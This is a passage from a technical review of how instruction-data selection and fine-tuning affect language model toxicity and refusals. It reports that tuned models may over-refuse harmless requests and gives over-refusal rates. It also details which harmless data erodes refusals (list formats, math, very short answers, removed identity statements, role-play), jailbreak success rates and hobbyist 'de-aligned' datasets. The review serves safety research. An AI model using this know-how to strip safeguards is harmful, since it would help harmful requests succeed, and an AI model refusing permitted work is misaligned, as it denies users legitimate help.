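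*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) covers more recent models but doesn't isolate the effect of quality either. It compared four Llama and Gemma base models with their developers' tuned versions, and the tuned version was less toxic in every case. The developers' tuning probably included deliberate safety examples, so this result doesn't show what ordinary instruction data would do.

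### Refusals inherited from chatbots

Wang and colleagues noticed that their models were less toxic than the chatbots that had written much of their data. ChatGPT produced toxic text for 27.7% of the prompts and GPT-4 for 10.6%, compared with 0.1% for the 13B model tuned on the full mixture. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the tuned models overfit on refusals and learned to refuse anything even moderately toxic, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 balance refusing with being helpful. If so, the tuned models should also refuse many harmless requests, but the researchers did not test this.

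The age of the data could matter too. Ivison and colleagues measured a toxicity of 27.7% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.5% for the June version. If the later version refuses more, models tuned on datasets that ChatGPT wrote a few months apart could learn to refuse different amounts.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found the same inheritance using a different test. They tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA base models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations and answers, mostly from ChatGPT, that users and researchers had collected for other purposes. They then ran RealToxicityPrompts, which has a model continue sentences from web pages and automatically scores the toxicity of the continuations. Models tuned on more of this data produced less toxic text. Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the models learning to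 abstain as ChatGPT does.

The same data lowered the models' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 17 to 10 for the 7B model and from 20 to 15 for the 13B model. A dataset can reduce both toxicity and factual accuracy, so an improvement in one doesn't show that the other improved.

Data quantity can confound evaluations of selection. If toxicity falls as a model sees more ChatGPT responses, a model tuned on 5% of a dataset may be more toxic than one tuned on all of it, no matter how its developers chose the 5%. Comparing the selected subset with the full dataset, instead of with a random subset of the same size, would then make the selector look harmful.

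### Datasets with the refusals removed

The most direct way to test whether refusals explain the low toxicity is to remove them from the data and retrain the model. Hobbyists who wanted chatbots that answer everything have already stripped the refusals from popular datasets and published both the data and the models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, calls these datasets "de-aligned" and cites WizardLM-7B-Uncensored as a prominent example.

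Comparing that model with the original WizardLM-7B would be a good natural experiment, though an imperfect one, because the de-aligned datasets are smaller than the originals and also leave out responses that their makers considered biased or moralising. Published toxicity scores for such a pair, from the same test and with the same training settings, are hard to find, so the refusal explanation remains plausible but unproven.

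The ShareGPT results don't settle whether refusals explain the low toxicity, because it is unclear whether the training data still contained them. Wang and colleagues downloaded their copy from a repository with "unfiltered" in its name, which might suggest that someone had already removed the refusals, but they used the folder of raw conversations and did no further filtering. If the refusals were still there, the ShareGPT models' low toxicity fits the refusal explanation. Otherwise, something else in the chatbots' style must have lowered it.

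*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset and compared filtered and unfiltered versions of it. Unlike ordinary instruction data, this dataset consists of pairs of better and worse answers and includes deliberate safety data. Filtering made no significant difference to the toxicity of OPT and Pythia models on RealToxicityPrompts, and only GPT-2 models changed in the expected way. Cleaner data therefore does not necessarily mean less toxic output, but these results provide little evidence about refusals in ordinary instruction data.

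### Selectors tested for toxicity

Papers on selectors tend to report TruthfulQA results but not toxicity. *MADS* (2026) compares Deita and IFD on six benchmarks, and *Token Cleaning* (2025), which selects individual tokens instead of whole examples, uses seven. Both papers include TruthfulQA in their main results, but neither set of benchmarks includes a toxicity test.

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA and on several subsets chosen by AlpaGasus and LESS. Their "Safety & Helpfulness" score doesn't measure toxic output. It combines a test of moral judgement with TruthfulQA and a multiple-choice version of ToxiGen in which the model has to recognise hateful statements. A model could recognise all of these statements and still write hateful ones when asked.

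| Training data for Llama-2-7B | Safety & Helpfulness | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| AlpaGasus, 5,305 examples from Alpaca | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| AlpaGasus, 9,229 examples from Dolly | 42.7 | 21.5 |
| LESS, selected for MMLU | 55.4 | 4.4 |
| LESS, selected for TyDiQA | 55.1 | 5.1 |
| LESS, selected for BBH | 42.1 | 36.2 |
| LIMA | 43.3 | 33.1 |

The two highest scores come from models tuned on LESS subsets, one selected for exam questions and the other for questions about a passage. Both models beat Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained for safety and which scored 51.8. This is more likely because the subsets' very short responses are good practice for multiple-choice tests than because exam-style data made the models safer than Llama-2-Chat.

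The score also depends on training details. Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, a technique called NEFTune, raised the score for the BBH subset from 42.1 to 51.3 with the same training examples. Shi and colleagues wanted to compare training methods, and their subsets differ in size and source, so the table can't be used to rank the selectors.

*Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces GRADEX, which sorts examples into tasks, such as the 38 types of instruction in Alpaca, and looks for the combination of tasks that gives the lowest loss on a target. Training a separate model on every combination would be too slow, so GRADEX trains once on everything and uses gradients to estimate the loss for each combination. One version then scores each task by the average estimated loss of the combinations that include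 it, and keeps the tasks with the lowest averages.

With ToxiGen and TruthfulQA as targets, GRADEX beat LESS and DSIR, which selects text that resembles a target sample, by 3.8% on average. This average combines both tests, so it doesn't show how much toxicity changed. It also doesn't show whether GRADEX beats random selection. The paper gives a reason to doubt that LESS, which selects data by gradient similarity, would work well with a toxicity target. For pairs of Alpaca tasks, gradient similarity had a correlation of less than 0.2 with the loss after training on both.

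The clearest improvement over random data comes from a method that selects plain text rather than instructions. In *Get more for less* (2024), a selector called GOT-D chose 10,000 or 20,000 passages for further training of the smallest GPT-2 model. It selected either text similar to 2,500 clean samples or text unlike 2,500 toxic ones. The researchers measured worst-case toxicity by generating 25 continuations of each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts and averaging the highest toxicity score from each prompt. GOT-D reduced toxicity substantially, and neither random selection nor DSIR matched it.

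That result shows that selecting data for low toxicity can reduce toxicity in a base model. AlpaGasus, IFD and Deita select data by other criteria. No published study seems to have tuned a base model on instructions selected by one of these methods and compared its toxic output, or its answers to harmful requests, with those of a model tuned on randomly selected instructions.

### The missing experiment

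Such an experiment would not be expensive, since AlpaGasus and LESS subsets are already public and the models can be small. It needs four kinds of training set of equal size: a selected subset and a random subset from the same pool, each with its refusals intact and with its refusals replaced by ordinary examples. Let $T_S$ and $T_R$ be the toxicity of the models tuned on the selected and random subsets, and let $T_S^-$ and $T_R^-$ be the toxicity after the replacement. The part of the selector's effect that depends on refusals is then

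$$\Delta=(T_S-T_R)-(T_S^--T_R^-)$$

If a selector affects toxicity only because it keeps more or fewer refusals than random selection would, the second bracket should be close to zero. If the second bracket is as large as the first, the selector is changing toxicity in some other way, perhaps through the style or source of the responses. Adding a random subset with the same mix of sources as the selected one would help separate the effect of style from that of source.

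The base model should rarely refuse anything before tuning. That rules out Qwen, whose pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests, as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes. The tests should include ToxiGen, harmful requests, and safe requests that resemble the harmful ones. The researchers should count how many of the non-toxic continuations are refusals, which would test Wang and colleagues' hypothesis directly.

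One run per training set would not be enough. *Chasing Random* repeated its random baseline and, in one comparison, used the worst of the random runs to avoid overstating the baseline's performance. For toxicity, it would be better to report every run, because scores could vary widely. If the standard deviation between runs were 10 points, five runs each for the selected and random subsets would still leave a 95% margin of error of about 15 points on the difference between their mean scores.

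The effect of IFD selection on toxicity could depend heavily on the pool. In a mixed pool, IFD favours ShareGPT, which would probably reduce toxicity, since Wang and colleagues' 7B models scored 77.5% for toxicity when tuned on Flan and 5.5% when tuned on ShareGPT. The effect would probably be much smaller in Alpaca alone, where one model wrote every response.

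## Refusal in aligned models tuned on high-scoring harmless data

Further tuning can weaken an aligned model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In one medical dataset, low-scoring examples weakened refusals more than high-scoring ones did. The most relevant studies did not compare high-scoring data with a random sample of the same size, so it is still unknown whether high-scoring data weakens refusals less than a random sample would.

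### The damage from ordinary instruction data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 human-written examples. They then tested the models on HEx-PHI, which they built from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the mean harmfulness score and the share of responses rated 5, the maximum.

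| Model | Training data | Score before | Score after | Rated 5 before | Rated 5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 | 2.47 | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 | 2.11 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 | 1.79 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 | 1.61 | 0.6% | 12.1% |

A single epoch of tuning was enough to cause this damage, and the Llama-2 runs used the officially recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Training for more epochs did not always increase it, probably because an overfitted model gets worse at answering any request, including a harmful one.

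The damage also varied by category. The tuned models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other requests, so a small average increase can hide a large one in a few categories.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that learning to be helpful may conflict with it. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a tuned model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but has become more likely to comply.

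### High-rated and low-rated medical answers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, made the most direct comparison of high-scoring and low-scoring data. They used five open reward models to score the answers in a harmless set of 26,357 medical questions and answers. For each reward model, they tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct once on the 4,000 highest-scoring examples and once on the 4,000 lowest-scoring. They then measured the attack success rate on 5,000 plain harmful questions from SALAD-Bench and on 5,000 that included a jailbreak.

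With all five reward models, Llama-3 was safer after tuning on the high-scoring examples than after tuning on the low-scoring ones. The two sets are the same size, so the number of examples can't explain the difference.

Untuned Llama-3 had an attack success rate of 4.44% on plain questions and 36.70% on jailbreaks. Tuning on the whole medical dataset raised these rates to 15.34% and 95.82%. Li and colleagues say that the high-scoring subsets did not "significantly" reduce safety compared with the untuned model, but they don't support this with a statistical test.

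The high-scoring subsets also involve far less training than the whole dataset, which could explain some of the apparently large improvement. With the paper's standard settings of three epochs and 64 examples per update, 4,000 examples give about 188 updates, compared with almost 1,200 for the whole dataset. The learning rate rises for the first 100 updates, more than half of the shorter run.

A random subset of 4,000 examples would have shown how much of the improvement came from selection, but Li and colleagues did not include one. Let $A_T$, $A_R$ and $A_B$ be the attack success rates after tuning on the top, random and bottom subsets. The gap they measured is the sum of two parts:

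$$A_B-A_T=(A_B-A_R)+(A_R-A_T)$$

Only $A_R-A_T$ measures the benefit of selecting high-scoring data. If the bottom subsets are unusually damaging and the top ones are average, the whole gap comes from $A_B-A_R$. Discarding the worst examples would then help, but keeping only the best would bring no further benefit.

The five results are also not fully independent, because all of them come from one dataset and one aligned model, and three of the reward models are derived from the same Llama-3.1 model. Even so, subsets selected with different reward models differed in about half of their examples, and the safety of the tuned model varied with the reward model. A developer who selected data this way would still have to test the tuned model.

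### Answer format

Li and colleagues also looked for features of the data that might explain the damage. They started from a dataset that caused almost none, 26,346 questions about Singapore answered by GPT-4. Many of these answers use headings and numbered lists. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite the answers in three other datasets in the same style, then compared models tuned on the original and rewritten answers. The table gives Llama-3's attack success rates in percent.

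| Training data | Plain questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.44 | 36.70 |
| Singapore | 4.10 | 28.98 |
| Medical, original | 15.34 | 95.82 |
| Medical, reformatted | 4.50 | 70.28 |
| Python code, original | 4.32 | 73.38 |
| Python code, reformatted | 2.68 | 36.68 |
| Science and mathematics, original | 3.74 | 57.32 |
| Science and mathematics, reformatted | 1.54 | 32.16 |

The researchers repeated the experiment with Mistral and Qwen2. Across the three models, reformatting lowered the attack success rate in 17 of 18 comparisons, but it did not always restore the original level of safety. After tuning on the reformatted medical answers, Llama-3 still failed on 70.28% of jailbreaks, almost twice its rate before tuning.

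Reformatting changed the content of answers as well as their layout. One original medical answer named four types of lung tumour in a single sentence. The new version was a long article that added a figure for how common the cancer is. The rewritten answers also came from a close relative of Llama-3 and were much easier for Llama-3 to predict. Its training loss on the medical data fell from 1.23 to 0.55. Examples with a low loss generally change a model less, so Llama-3's refusals may survive simply because it has less to learn.

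The researchers offer a similar explanation, arguing that aligned models have all learned from much the same chatbot-style text and that more text in this style does little harm. If so, a selector that favours polished chatbot answers could protect refusals for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

Lists may not be protective in themselves. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by He and colleagues that seems to show the opposite effect. Tuning on 100 random harmless examples gave an attack success rate of 13%, compared with more than 70% for 100 harmless examples that a safety-based method had picked as especially risky. Lists, bullet points and mathematics questions were overrepresented among the risky examples. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on how closely an answer resembles the model's own writing, since a bare list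 of names is quite unlike a chatbot's annotated list.

Answer length also seems to matter. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 harmless examples with answers of different lengths. Answers of fewer than four tokens weakened refusal most, although the researchers tested only one category of HEx-PHI. They suggest that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a response, which are the only ones a very short answer trains. Quality scores often penalise one-word answers, so removing them might be one way that selection helps.

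But selecting longer answers isn't necessarily safer. Zhang and colleagues found that the most damaging examples in Alpaca and Dolly tended to have longer responses and open-ended questions. Deita and IFD often favour such examples.

### Reward scores for reformatted answers

Four of the five reward models scored most of the reformatted answers lower than the originals on both the medical data (59% to 86% of answers, depending on the model) and the Python data (61% to 92%). The results for science and mathematics were closer to even. If reward scores predicted how training affects refusals, the reformatted answers should have scored higher.

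InternLM2 was the exception, raising the scores of 92% of the medical answers and 97% of the Python answers. It scored 87.6 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the other four scored between 92.9 and 94.3. Choosing a reward model by its RewardBench score would therefore have favoured the models whose scores were a poorer guide to safety here.

Li and colleagues conclude that reward models are unreliable. This seems too harsh, because a reward model scores the quality of an answer, and some of the reformatted answers were worse. One instruction was to write a line of Python that squares a list of numbers. The original answer was just the correct line of code. The reformatted answer quoted that line as a calculation to carry out, then worked out the squares by hand, which nobody had asked for. A lower score was reasonable, and one reward model gave the original answer 20.9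 and the reformatted one −5.9.

The results show that a better answer is not always safer to train on. Models tuned on the rewritten datasets usually kept more of their refusals than models tuned on the original ones, even though some of the rewritten answers were less useful.

### Identity statements and role-play

About 15% of the Singapore answers include a phrase such as "as an AI language model". Many of the questions concern recent events, so GPT-4 typically responded with an apology, a disclaimer that it had no current information and then a general answer.

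The identity statements affected Llama-3 more than the format did. When Li and colleagues rewrote the Singapore answers as plain paragraphs, Llama-3's attack success rates were 3.06% on plain questions and 33.54% on jailbreaks, still slightly below the untuned levels. When they also removed the identity statements, the rates rose to 39.32% and 90.44%. On plain questions, removing the statements raised Mistral's rate from 24.00% to 37.98% but Qwen2's only from 4.34% to 5.78%.

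The researchers think that the statements reinforce the model's earlier safety training by restating that it is an AI assistant. But the phrases they searched for include "I'm sorry" and "I can't", so the edit also removed many partial refusals. At 15% of the dataset, it would have affected nearly 4,000 answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether the identity statements or the partial refusals protected the model. Smaller updates probably don't explain the protection, because removing the statements barely changed the training loss (1.15 before and 1.17 after).

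This result suggests one way quality selection could cause harm. Disclaimers make answers longer and less direct, and Li and colleagues advise developers not to include too many. A selector that gives answers with disclaimers lower scores could weaken refusals even if it removes no safety examples. But a model tuned on thousands of apologetic answers might start to refuse harmless requests, and the researchers did not test for this.

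Role-play, by contrast, usually made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Every instruction in the medical dataset includes a sentence telling the model that it is a medical professional. When Li and colleagues removed this sentence, the attack success rate of jailbreaks on Llama-3 fell from 95.82% to 77.30% with the original answers, and from 70.28% to 45.68% with the reformatted ones.

They also added a sentence to the Singapore instructions telling the model it was a tourist guide. This made only a modest difference when the instructions included the identity statements. In the plain-paragraph version without those statements, it raised Llama-3's rate on plain questions from 39.32% to 64.22%. The effect was less consistent on the other models, and Mistral became slightly safer in the same test.

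Role-play can't explain why the high-rated medical examples did less damage than the low-rated ones, because both groups contain the same role-play sentence. Role-play could matter in a mixed dataset, where a selector might favour instructions that assign a role.

### The top-rated tenth of Dolly

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared progressively stricter quality cuts in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*. They rated the data with DataMan, a small language model built to rate pretraining text. As a control for their other experiments, they tuned three aligned models on about 1,900 harmless Dolly examples. They had already removed refusals from Dolly, so a cut could not protect the models by keeping a larger share of refusals.

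The researchers then discarded the lowest-rated 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the examples and repeated the tuning. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's harmfulness scores for the responses to HEx-PHI.

| Share of data kept | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.69 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 2.74 | 2.20 |
| 90% | 2.33 | 2.92 | 2.08 |
| 70% | 2.28 | 2.65 | 2.32 |
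| 50% | 2.08 | 2.45 | 2.40 |
| 30% | 2.18 | 2.22 | 2.14 |
| 10% | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.69 |

The top-rated tenth did much less damage than the whole set on all three models. The paper also reports the variance of the ratings, from which one can calculate a margin of error. For two models with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ over 330 requests, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores is roughly

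$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{v_1+v_2}{330}}$$

For Llama-2, the variances are 2.84 with all the data and 1.57 with the top tenth, so the margin is 0.23. The drop from 2.25 to 1.65 is well outside that margin. The drops for the other two models are also well outside their margins, although these margins don't account for chance differences between training runs.

Only Llama-3 shows a consistent trend across the intermediate cuts, with its score falling at every step after the first cut. Llama-2's scores stay between 2.08 and 2.33 until only a tenth of the data remains. Qwen2's score rises to 2.40, above its full-data score, when the researchers keep the higher-rated half. If low-rated examples caused most of the damage, discarding the lower-rated half should have helped all three models.

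Even after tuning on the top tenth, the two Llama models were less safe than before. Their scores were still 0.52 and 0.45 above the untuned level, again well outside the margin. Qwen2's score returned to its original level.

### Dataset size as an alternative explanation

Keeping a tenth of the examples also cuts the amount of training to a tenth. Li and colleagues used five epochs at every size, so each model processed about 9,500 examples with all the data and about 950 with a tenth of it. A random tenth might have reduced the damage just as much, but the researchers did not test one.

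The closest available comparison is from Guan and colleagues, who tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Dolly examples. Its HEx-PHI score rose only from 1.18 to 1.21, whereas tuning on all of Dolly raised it to 1.61. In the DataMan experiment, tuning on about 190 top-rated examples raised the same model's score by 0.52, so there is no sign that choosing highly rated examples protects the model better than choosing a small random sample.

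This comparison is rough because the random sample was about half as large and the two teams used different judges. When Li and colleagues had five judge models rate the same 330 responses, the mean scores ranged from 3.17 to 3.58. The 100 random examples also cut Llama-2's MT-Bench score from 5.40 to 2.91, so some of the low harmfulness may reflect weaker answers.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on dataset size because they tested random subsets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples with the same judge and three epochs of training. The table gives attack success rates (%) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of harmful requests, DirectHarm4 and HarmBench. The figures for 1,000 examples are averages over three random draws.

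| Training data | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.00 | 9.50 |
| 1,000 random Dolly examples | 21.50 | 13.00 |
| 10,000 random Dolly examples | 80.50 | 80.00 |
| 1,000 random Alpaca examples | 26.25 | 14.00 |
| 10,000 random Alpaca examples | 61.75 | 47.50 |

(Zhang and colleagues also used HEx-PHI, but their paper gives identical figures for 1,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 Dolly examples on every model, which suggests a copying error.)

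To compare these results with the DataMan ones, let $H_0$ be a model's harmfulness before tuning, $H_{\text{large}}$ its harmfulness after tuning on the larger set, and $H_{\text{small}}$ its harmfulness after tuning on a set one tenth the size. The share of the damage that the smaller set avoids is

$$R=\frac{H_{\text{large}}-H_{\text{small}}}{H_{\text{large}}-H_0}$$

For Llama-3.1, the smaller random set avoids 85% to 95% of the damage with Dolly and 70% to 88% with Alpaca. In the DataMan experiment, keeping the top-rated tenth avoids 54% of the damage for Llama-2, 69% for Llama-3 and all of it for Qwen2. These percentages show that using less data could account for the whole improvement, but not which approach is better, because the measures and dataset sizes differ.

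More examples do not always raise the attack success rate. When Llama-3 was tuned on Alpaca, its rate on DirectHarm4 fell from 36.75% after 1,000 examples to 23.75% after 10,000. With Dolly, the dataset in the DataMan experiment, the same model's rate rose from 37.00% to 79.00%.

The timing of the damage may explain why short training is often safer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B while tuning it on 5,000 Dolly examples. The model's safety score, from a reward model, fell only from about 5 to 4 while its parameters moved fastest in a harmful direction, then dropped below 1 as the changes kept accumulating. A run on a few hundred examples might end before this steeper decline.

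Training length also makes Llama-3's steady improvement hard to interpret, because each stricter cut both raised the average rating and shortened the run. Training on random subsets of the same sizes would separate the two effects. Training longer on the top tenth would not be an adequate substitute, because repeating 190 examples many times could cause overfitting.

The DataMan results are therefore good evidence that harmless data can be unsafe to train on even when it is rated highly, but they only weakly support the claim that quality selection protects refusals. The medical comparison is more reliable because its high-scoring and low-scoring subsets were equal in size, and it supports avoiding the lowest-scoring answers. Neither experiment tested AlpaGasus, IFD or LESS on harmless data, and those methods could select quite different examples.

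## Selecting data with a safety signal

Some selectors rank harmless examples by how much training on them is likely to weaken refusals, and discard the riskiest. In most tests, this method preserves refusals better than discarding examples at random, with little measured loss of ability. Quality scores don't reliably remove these risky examples. In one direct measurement, a quality filter was about three times as likely as random selection to keep the examples that a safety ranking had flagged.

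### Gradients from harmful and safe answers

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What’s in Your “Safe” Data?*, simplified LESS to find the harmless examples that do the most damage. They took ten requests for help with illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and a safe one. They then computed the average gradient of Llama-2-7B-Chat's loss on the harmful answers, $g_{\text{harm}}$, and on the safe answers, $g_{\text{safe}}$. A training example $z$ with gradient $g(z)$ gets the score

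$$s(z)=\langle g(z),g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

By the same approximation as in LESS, a small training step of size $\eta$ on $z$ changes the gap between the two losses by

$$\Delta(\ell_{\text{safe}}-\ell_{\text{harm}})\approx\eta\,s(z)$$

Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so a high score means training on $z$ makes harmful answers more likely relative to safe ones. He and colleagues normalise the gradients, as LESS does, so this relation holds only up to a scale factor. Unlike LESS, the method has no warm-up training. It also uses only the first ten tokens of each response, where a model usually refuses or begins to comply.

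He et al. removed harmful examples and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, ranked the rest and tuned the model on 100 examples at a time. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 520 harmful requests, averaged over five runs. Before tuning, the model's rate was 0%.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 riskiest examples | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 least risky examples | 3.8 | 17.5 |
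| Full dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

The score is better at finding damaging examples than safe ones. On Dolly, the 100 examples it ranked as least risky did more damage than random ones, but the runs varied enough that this could be chance.

The scoring needs the safe answers as well as the harmful ones. When He and colleagues scored Alpaca by similarity to the harmful answers alone, training on the 100 lowest-ranked examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the highest-ranked. An example's gradient may be unlike those of the harmful answers but even less like those of the safe answers, in which case training on it still favours harm.

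Of the 100 riskiest examples in Alpaca, 45 asked for a list when the reference was illegal activities. When the reference was hate speech, 32 were mathematics or unit conversions. He and colleagues then tuned on 100 randomly chosen list examples, which gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and on 100 mathematics examples, which gave 56.3%. Rewriting the responses of 100 random examples as lists, in some cases just by putting "1." in front, raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, so the list format itself can make a model less safe, whatever the content.

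### A ranker trained in two nested optimizations

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, learn a ranking by giving each training example $z_i$ an adjustable weight $\sigma_i(\omega)$. The inner optimization tunes a model on the weighted examples. The outer one chooses the weights so that the tuned model has a low loss on a separate set of safe examples:

$$\min_\omega\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);z_j^{\text{safe}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z_i)$$

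Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every change to the data weights. SEAL instead trains two copies of the model while it adjusts the weights, one on the weighted data alone and one on the weighted data plus the safe set. If the second copy predicts an example worse than the first does, the example probably conflicts with the safe set, so SEAL lowers the example's weight.

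Shen and colleagues mostly used a version that needs less compute. It has no second copy and lowers an example's weight in proportion to its loss, which presumably also penalises harmless examples that are just hard to predict.

SEAL's main experiment used a mixture of 90,000 ordinary examples from the SlimOrca dataset and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. SEAL kept the top-ranked 80% of this mixture. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model tuned on the whole mixture. Averaged over three sets of test prompts, SEAL's win rate was higher than random selection's by 8.5 percentage points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.7 points on Merlinite-7B. On the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, the differences were 13.0 and 11.5 points.

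These results show that SEAL can clean a contaminated dataset, which is an easier task than ranking harmless data. Unsafe examples made up a fifth of the mixture, and SEAL discarded a fifth of it. The "safe" set was also more SlimOrca data, so a ranker could have done well by learning to recognise SlimOrca.

When all the data was harmless, SEAL's average lead over random selection shrank to 0.7 points. On HEx-PHI it was behind random selection, at 52.6% against 53.5%. Shen and colleagues describe the improvement on harmless data as slight.

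The amount of data matters here too. When Shen and colleagues kept 20% of the contaminated mixture for Merlinite, random selection raised the win rate on the two safety test sets by 15.2 points over training on everything. SEAL raised it by 14.2 or 14.5 points, depending on which small model ranked the data. SEAL had a clear advantage only when they kept 80%, where it gained 15.7 or 19.1 points and random selection gained 5.0.

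### The compliance direction

Zhang and colleagues built DataShield on an explanation of why harmless data weakens refusals. They took 100 harmful requests and ran each through the model twice, once followed by a harmful answer and once by a refusal. At each layer they averaged the activations $h$ over the response tokens and computed the mean difference:

$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[h\big(x_i,y_i^{\text{comply}}\big)-h\big(x_i,y_i^{\text{refuse}}\big)\Big]$$

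Both responses in a pair answer the same request $x_i$, so $v$ mostly reflects whether the model complies rather than what the request is about. Zhang and colleagues call it the compliance direction. They computed a separate harmfulness direction from the difference between harmless and harmful requests, measured just before the response begins. The two directions are almost perpendicular in the middle layers, so the model's compliance can change while its recognition of harm stays the same.

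Zhang and colleagues observed roughly this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After tuning on harmless data, the model's activations on harmful requests moved far along the compliance direction but very little along the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless requests still formed separate clusters. They conclude that the tuned model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but is more likely to answer the harmful ones than before.

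The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it. Separate clusters show that the information is still there, but the model might no longer use it when generating a response. A stronger test would cancel the shift along $v$ in the tuned model and check whether the refusals return.

DataShield scores a training example by how much more compliant its response is than the one the model would have given:

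$$\text{score}(x)=\big(h(y_{\text{data}})-h(y_{\text{model}})\big)\cdot v$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and comes from the layer where it best separates compliance from refusal. Generating a response to every instruction would be slow, so the program uses the activation at the last token of the instruction in place of $h(y_{\text{model}})$.

The table gives attack success rates in percent on DirectHarm4. The last two columns compare tuning on 10,000 examples with tuning on the 8,000 that remain after DataShield discards the riskiest fifth.

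| Model and dataset | Untuned | 1,000 random | 1,000 least risky | 10,000 unfiltered | 8,000 filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 12.75 | 36.75 | 1.50 | 23.75 | 14.25 |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 12.75 | 37.00 | 2.00 | 79.00 | 60.00 |
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 11.00 | 26.25 | 0.75 | 61.75 | 32.50 |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 11.00 | 21.50 | 3.25 | 80.50 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50 | 26.25 | 0.00 | 61.75 | 26.75 |
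| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50 | 26.75 | 10.20 | – | – |

(The paper's unfiltered results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly are identical to a different Llama-3 result, which suggests a copying error, so the table omits that comparison.)

In five of the six cases, the model tuned on the least risky 1,000 examples complied with fewer harmful requests than it had before tuning. Refusals already present in the data may be part of the reason. A refusal lies at the low end of the compliance direction, so DataShield would rank it among the least risky examples. Unlike He and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues don't describe removing refusals before ranking. They also didn't measure whether the tuned models had learned to refuse harmless requests as well.

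Discarding the riskiest fifth of the data is closer to what a developer would do. It lowered the attack success rate by 9.5 to 35 points, but the rate always stayed above the untuned model's, and far above it on Dolly.

A content filter did much worse. Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. After training on the 1,000 examples rated safest, Llama-3 had an attack success rate of 66.75%. Evidently, the content of a harmless example is a poor predictor of how training on it will affect a model.

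### Filtering a full training mixture

These experiments used at most about 112,000 training examples for each model. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy and colleagues filtered all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular instruction dataset. They took gradients from only the last four blocks of layers in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and compressed them to 64 numbers per layer. This took about an hour on eight H100 processors. They discarded the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe responses and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

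They compared SafeTulu with three other ways of discarding 20%: at random, by a language model's rating of how unsafe the content was, and by He and colleagues' score. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate under a jailbreak that adds an optimised string of text to the request, followed by the over-refusal rate. Both are percentages averaged over three training seeds.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
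|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 / 65.3 | 38.0 / 70.9 | 48.3 / 49.5 | 11.7 / 68.6 |
| Random removal | 52.0 / 69.7 | 40.0 / 61.6 | 48.0 / 47.7 | 9.7 / 63.8 |
| Content rating | 47.3 / 69.2 | 39.0 / 70.0 | 46.3 / 57.3 | 8.7 / 73.5 |
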